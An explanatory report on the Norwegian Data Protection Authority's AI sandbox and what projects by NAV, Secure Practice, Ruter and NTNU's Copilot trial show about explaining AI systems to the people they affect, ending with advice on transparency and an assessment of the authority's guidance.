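*Better Together?* (2024) examined how explanations help people with little knowledge of AI understand and discuss a public-sector system. People working alone engaged more deeply with the explanations and did better on the study's tasks than people in groups. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against deploying the system. This gives NAV a reason to let advisers study the explanations alone during training and discuss them afterwards. The study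 is much weaker evidence about over-reliance, because a person can understand how a model works and still accept its mistakes.

NAV could test the explanations directly by giving advisers fictitious cases with predictions, some of them deliberately wrong, and showing explanations to only half of the advisers. If the explanations worked as the authority hoped, the advisers who saw them would reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.

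### What NAV and its partners tested

The exit report shows mock-ups of the screens and describes the discussions behind them, but it gives no measurements of whether advisers or people on sick leave understood the explanations or acted differently because of them. NAV planned a pilot in which a few advisers would say whether the predictions and explanations seemed reasonable. The pilot had not started by May 2021 because NAV was unsure of the legal basis.

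Later research with NAV did show explanations to members of the public. According to AI4Users' *About the project*, the project worked with the agency from 2020 to 2025 on making AI understandable to non-experts, including citizens and case handlers. In a 2022 study, reported in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* (2024), Schmager, Grøder and colleagues showed 20 people a prototype of a public service portal that offered a sick-leave prediction. The prototype included a chart of the process that showed the case handler's place in it, a table of the data and the reasons for using them, and an interactive chart of which factors mattered most. The participants then chose whether to consent.

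Nineteen of them did. After using the prototype, about 40 per cent rated their comfort with AI higher than before, about 40 per cent the same and 20 per cent lower. These figures are limited evidence of the explanations' effect. The first question was about AI in public services generally and the second about "such a tool", so the two ratings measure slightly different things. Everyone saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group. Some participants also agreed without reading everything. One said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government."

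People who trust NAV may agree whatever it tells them, so their consent is a poor test of an explanation. Schmager, whose doctorate examined how citizens and employees reacted to the system, was most surprised by how much Norwegians trusted the state, according to the University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence should help people, not replace them* (2025). In the 2022 study by Schmager and colleagues, participants had to agree before NAV could make a prediction, whereas under the plan in the exit report, NAV would make one unless the person objected. The prototype also explained the system before any prediction existed, so the study could not show whether people would understand the three factors in each direction.

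### The legal basis and the outcome

NAV needed one legal basis for using the model on people currently on sick leave and another for training it on health data about people previously on sick leave. The authority accepted that the existing rules on follow-up could cover the use, but doubted that they covered the training. NAV could not use the model without a lawful way to train it, which Gulbrandsen described in a slide as a "Catch-22".

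The lawyer at NAV had suggested to Høgåsen that training a model might resemble the way advisers learn from old cases. But an adviser remembers a limited number of cases from their own work, while the model would process diagnoses, absence histories and doctors' free-text comments about very many people whom NAV no longer followed up and who would not benefit directly from better predictions. The authority concluded that such an intrusive use of data needed a clear basis in law. NAV also did not list these people among the audiences for its explanations, although the model could not be built without their data.

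The Norwegian Data Protection Authority did not impose a flat prohibition. Its English summary of the project, *NAV*, calls the basis for training uncertain and recommends legislation if NAV is to develop the model further. That recommendation had apparently led to nothing when Paul and Åm wrote their article, so the obstacle that had held back the pilot in 2021 seems to have remained for years after the sandbox project ended.

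NAV has also continued to have difficulties with sick leave. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, criticised the responsible ministry in *Navs innsats for å forhindre frafall fra arbeidslivet* for not ensuring that NAV follows up people on sick leave well enough. Work on other kinds of decision support has continued. *Digitale vurderinger i Nav* (2024), a note from the Norwegian research institute Fafo, proposed a model that NAV could test for assessing what help people need. In 2026 Fafo reported on focus groups about an AI-based tool for such assessments.

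NAV has also tried asking people on sick leave for their own forecasts. *Følgeevaluering av to regionale utprøvinger med kartlegging av sykmeldtes jobbforventninger* describes trials in Vest-Viken and Øst-Viken, where NAV asks people how long they expect to be away, whether they expect to return to their current job and how they get on with their employer. NAV uses the answers to sort cases by how much follow-up they need. People know what they answered and can correct it if their situation changes, though they may misjudge their own recovery.

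## What other projects learned from users, and the advice drawn from them

NAV had to explain its predictions to its own advisers and to people on sick leave. Two other sandbox participants, Secure Practice and Ruter, had different audiences. Secure Practice, an information-security company, wanted to profile employees on behalf of their employers. Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, wanted to suggest journeys to passengers in its app. Employees had more at stake than passengers, who could ignore a bad suggestion, because a profile could affect what an employer thought of them.

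### Secure Practice and the employer's power

Secure Practice joined the sandbox's first round in March 2021. In its summary of the project, the authority describes a service that profiles employees by the cyber-security risk they pose to their organisation. Each employee then gets training adapted to their category. This could benefit everyone, since people who already recognise fraudulent emails wouldn't have to take a course on them.

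The employer also decides on pay, promotion and dismissal, and a record of who needs a course also shows who has been careless. An employee told about the profiling will therefore probably care less about how the model works than about who can see the result and what else they might do with it. Refusing may look suspicious, so an employer can rarely rely on an employee's consent being freely given.

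Suppose an employer writes to its staff:

> We use artificial intelligence to give you security training suited to your needs.

This is true, but it leaves out everything an employee might worry about. A more useful message, also invented, might read:

> You clicked on two of the four practice emails we sent in March, so the system has suggested a ten-minute course on suspicious links. Your manager can see the average for your department but not your result. We do not use the results in appraisals. If you think the record is wrong, you can ask us to correct it.

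Whether staff can trust the second message depends on the system behind it. If an administrator can look up individual results, staff have no way to check the promise about the manager, and in a department of three people even an average reveals a good deal. A technical barrier would do more for trust here than better wording.

The explanation may also change how people behave. If employees learn that reporting their own mistakes raises their risk score, they have a reason to keep quiet, and the organisation becomes less secure. To avoid this, an employer would do better to tell employees that reported mistakes won't count against them, and to keep to that, than to be vague about the factors.

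Norway's Working Environment Act also requires employers to discuss control measures with employee representatives as early as possible. Before a measure starts, the employer must tell the affected staff its purpose, practical consequences and expected duration. Tailored training may count as a control measure, depending on its design, and an employer with access to individual risk profiles would probably struggle to argue that it doesn't.

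The supplier knows how the profiling works, but the employer has the relationship with the staff, which raises the question of who should explain it to them. One unnamed sandbox participant told Stenstadvold and colleagues that the project had helped it choose an architecture that avoided too large a role under the GDPR. It had also learned how to describe its technology to customers and built up the necessary documentation. Limiting that role is a sensible aim for a small supplier, but the smaller the role, the more the explanation depends on a customer who understands the model less well. The documentation therefore has to be good enough for an employer to answer its employees' questions.

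### What participants said about focus groups

Some projects in the sandbox used focus groups to understand the people affected by their systems. One participant told Stenstadvold and colleagues that learning such methods had been very positive. Another had learned how demanding it is to communicate with its users about AI and privacy, and thought the project had made it better at doing so. A third said that having to explain the technology thoroughly to caseworkers and end users had been a wake-up call. It then went ahead with a prototype based on what it had learned.

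These remarks come from six interviews with project participants, and the evaluators did not link them to particular projects. The mention of caseworkers suggests a public body, but assigning any of the three remarks to Secure Practice or Ruter would be a guess. The evaluators also did not report how many users took part, which explanations they saw or which they preferred.

The remarks support the idea that trying to explain a system can expose problems to the people building it. That is a reason to start work on explanations early, but it doesn't show that users understood the final explanation. The participants were describing their own improvement, and people who have just put months into a project are likely to feel they learned something.

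Employees in a focus group may not say what they fear about a profile if their employer organised the meeting or a manager is in the room. A supplier in Secure Practice's position would learn more by having someone independent run the groups and by speaking to union representatives separately.

### Ruter and the purpose of a travel suggestion

Ruter took part in 2022, while planning to use AI for personalised travel suggestions. Ruter's *Kunstig intelligens (AI) inn i bærekraftarbeidet* (2023), a chapter of its annual report, gives the reasons for the plan. The company wanted more people to walk, cycle, or use public transport and shared vehicles such as scooters, which would help meet climate targets, including zero growth in car traffic. It also wanted to stay attractive in an increasingly competitive market.

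So a suggestion in the app would serve both the passenger and Ruter. The explanation "We suggest this bus because you often travel at eight" may describe the data accurately, but it leaves out that Ruter would like the passenger to leave the car at home. Most people in Oslo would hardly object to that aim, but they should still know about it, because someone who only wants the fastest route may reasonably give less weight to a suggestion that also has another goal.

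Ruter and the authority discussed how open the company could be about its use of personal data, including why it collects them. The hardest question was how precisely Ruter had to define its purposes in advance, since much of AI's appeal is that it finds unexpected connections. The GDPR expects an organisation to state a specific purpose when it collects data. If Ruter told passengers that it used their journeys "to improve our services", that purpose would cover almost any discovery, but passengers would learn almost nothing. The purpose "to suggest departures on routes you often take" is informative but narrow. If the model later predicted which passengers were about to stop buying monthly tickets, Ruter could not start using it for marketing based on that stated purpose alone. It would first have to assess whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one and tell passengers about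 it.

A layered notice is one way to handle this. The first layer is a short message at the moment when the passenger makes a choice, and further layers hold the detail for those who want it. For Ruter, the first layer might look like this (the wording is invented):

> Would you like personal travel suggestions? We would use your journeys from the past three months. We favour public transport, cycling and walking, because we want fewer people to drive.

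The passenger could then accept, decline or open a second layer showing which journeys Ruter would use and how to delete them. The full privacy notice would be a third layer. Many people will read only the first message, so it has to state the aim and the data used. Any new purpose would need a new message at the top, since almost nobody would see a change made only in the third layer.

Ruter acknowledged that it depended on the public's trust, and that making its digital products more individual created a need for clear, understandable and user-friendly information. Its chapter does not mention testing such information on passengers. Ruter was free not to follow the authority's advice, so the advice alone does not show what passengers later saw in the app. *A.I. in Ruter* (Imam, 2023), a presentation from November 2023, reproduced a national overview of 135 public-sector AI projects. Ruter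 had 13 of them, more than any other organisation. Personalised travel recommendations and "explainable AI" were separate items on the list.

Another Ruter project shows the limits of in-app notices. In spring 2022 the company began developing a model to help decide when and where to check tickets, and it started a pilot that November. The share of passengers who paid had fallen from 94.4 per cent in 2019 to 86.5 per cent in 2021, before recovering to 91.8 per cent in 2022. Ruter recognised early that a model trained on past inspections could become predictable and biased. If inspectors have mostly visited certain stops, the data will mostly contain offences found there. Ruter built the pilot model on the assumption that its historical data was skewed in this way.

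A passenger on a heavily checked line arguably needs an explanation more than one who receives a poor travel suggestion. But the passenger on the checked line never turns on a feature, so Ruter has no obvious moment to explain anything. The model selects places and times to inspect rather than individuals, so it is also less clear that the GDPR's duties to inform would apply to its output. Ruter could publish a general account of how it plans inspections, though fare dodgers would learn from too much detail which lines to take.

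### What Copilot adds

NAV, Secure Practice and Ruter each had a system with one main task, so they could at least list the data it would use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) examined in the sandbox, is harder to describe this way. The authority framed that project around what happens when someone switches it on.

The assistant's answer depends on what the employee asks and which documents and emails it can reach. One request may involve only a draft letter, while another may bring up an old message about a colleague's illness. A list of the three most important factors, like the one NAV planned for its advisers, would make little sense here. Staff need to know where the assistant can search and that its answers may be wrong. The colleague in the old message also has an interest, but won't see any notice the assistant displays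 because they aren't using it.

Microsoft launched the product in November 2023, after the authority had published "How to succeed with transparency". The report's cases come from a time when most sandbox projects concerned prediction and classification. The basic duties are the same for generative AI, but the practical examples may not apply.

### From the projects to advice

Transparency was a recurring theme in applications to the sandbox, which may explain why the authority chose it for its first report across several projects. In its summary, the authority says transparency covers legal requirements, ethical questions and technological issues of communication and design. This breadth is useful because a notice can include everything listed in Article 13 and still be hard to find if the design puts it four taps away.

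Stenstadvold and colleagues do not name the three projects that the report presents, but NAV and Ruter are likely to be among them, since both set out to work on transparency in the sandbox. Together, the projects support the advice in the table below. The authority gave some of this advice directly, above all to NAV. The rest is inferred from the problems that Secure Practice and Ruter faced.

| Question | Advice the projects support | Where it comes from |
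| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom to tell? | Treat the person affected and the staff who use the result as separate audiences, and settle who will answer their questions | NAV's two main audiences; the split between supplier and employer at Secure Practice |
| What to tell them? | Start with the purpose, including the organisation's own interest, then give the data, the main reasons and who can see the result | Ruter for purpose, NAV for reasons, Secure Practice for access |
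| When? | Before the system uses the data, while the person can still object, and again when there is a result | NAV's plan to give notice before making a prediction |
| In what form? | Use plain words rather than mathematics, and keep the detail available for those who need it | The authority's advice to NAV |
| How to check it? | Try the explanation on the people who will receive it, before launch | The unnamed projects that used focus groups |

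The advice in the last row has the weakest support, but the other four rows depend on it, because an organisation can follow them and still produce a text that people misread. Asking people "Was this clear?" mostly gets a polite yes. A better test is to take the text away and ask people what will happen to them, which data the system used and what they can do if they disagree. The organisation could also give half of the group a different version to learn which one works better.

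Small groups are good for finding unclear sentences. If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of ten will do so, and a single puzzled reader is often enough to show what needs rewriting. But a group of ten provides poor evidence that the text works. If eight of them answer correctly, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample, which volunteers in a focus group rarely are. People testing an early prototype with an imaginary profile also have nothing at stake. They may say they want every detail, then skip the real notice when they are in a hurry.

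### Whether the guidance is concrete enough

Several informants in the 2023 evaluation welcomed reports like the one on transparency. Stenstadvold and colleagues wanted more of them, but sensibly added that they become worthwhile only once several projects have covered the same theme.

The strongest sign that the sandbox's advice is usable comes from a participating organisation, which said it could now develop AI-based decision support in a whole range of areas because the project had settled the basic questions about transparency. But the organisation had spent months in discussion with the authority, and people who only read a report don't get that help.

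The evaluators saw two gaps for those readers. First, their legal expert noted that the exit reports rarely cited earlier practice or guidance from the European Data Protection Board and other regulators. A reader therefore can't easily tell whether a piece of advice is settled law or the Norwegian authority's own view, which matters a lot when the advice isn't binding. Second, although participants praised the authority's legal knowledge, some wanted more expertise in technology, and the authority's own staff conceded that technology should have received more attention. This is a weakness for explainability, because a lawyer can say that an explanation must be meaningful without knowing whether a given method describes the model correctly.

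Some users wanted more depth, but one informant praised the sandbox's clear language and thought it suited small companies and entrepreneurs with few resources. Stenstadvold and colleagues suggested writing reports at two levels, so that developers could apply the findings in their own work while other readers still had an accessible version. They also proposed a register of recurring topics. They recommended that the authority test its reports on users and adjust them, much as an organisation should do with its own explanations.

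A few figures show how much attention the sandbox's work received, but none show whether people used it. Newsletter subscriptions grew from 115 in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023. The evaluators list 73 views for the recording of the January 2023 webinar on communicating about AI, compared with 264 for a March 2023 webinar on keeping algorithms under control and 436 for an October 2022 webinar on learning from data one doesn't have. These numbers are small, and a webinar's title can affect how many people watch it, but they don't suggest a large audience for advice on how to write explanations.

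The evaluators wanted more reports that draw on several projects, but this seems to have had little effect. The authority's English-language list, with entries up to February 2026, contains 17 project reports, and "How to succeed with transparency" is still the only one that does so. The authority may have used the lessons in other guidance, but a developer who goes to the list for advice on a topic such as bias still has to gather it from reports on individual projects.

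The next evaluation, *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* (2024) ("Both watchdog and guide dog?"), examined the authority as a whole. The Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ) carried it out for the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance. According to the director's summary in the authority's annual report for 2024, DFØ found that the authority achieved a lot with scarce resources but needed strengthening, and made several recommendations on further efficiency and guidance. The director replied that this had been a priority in 2024 and would remain one. This commitment concerns guidance in general, and the summary does not mention the advice on transparency.
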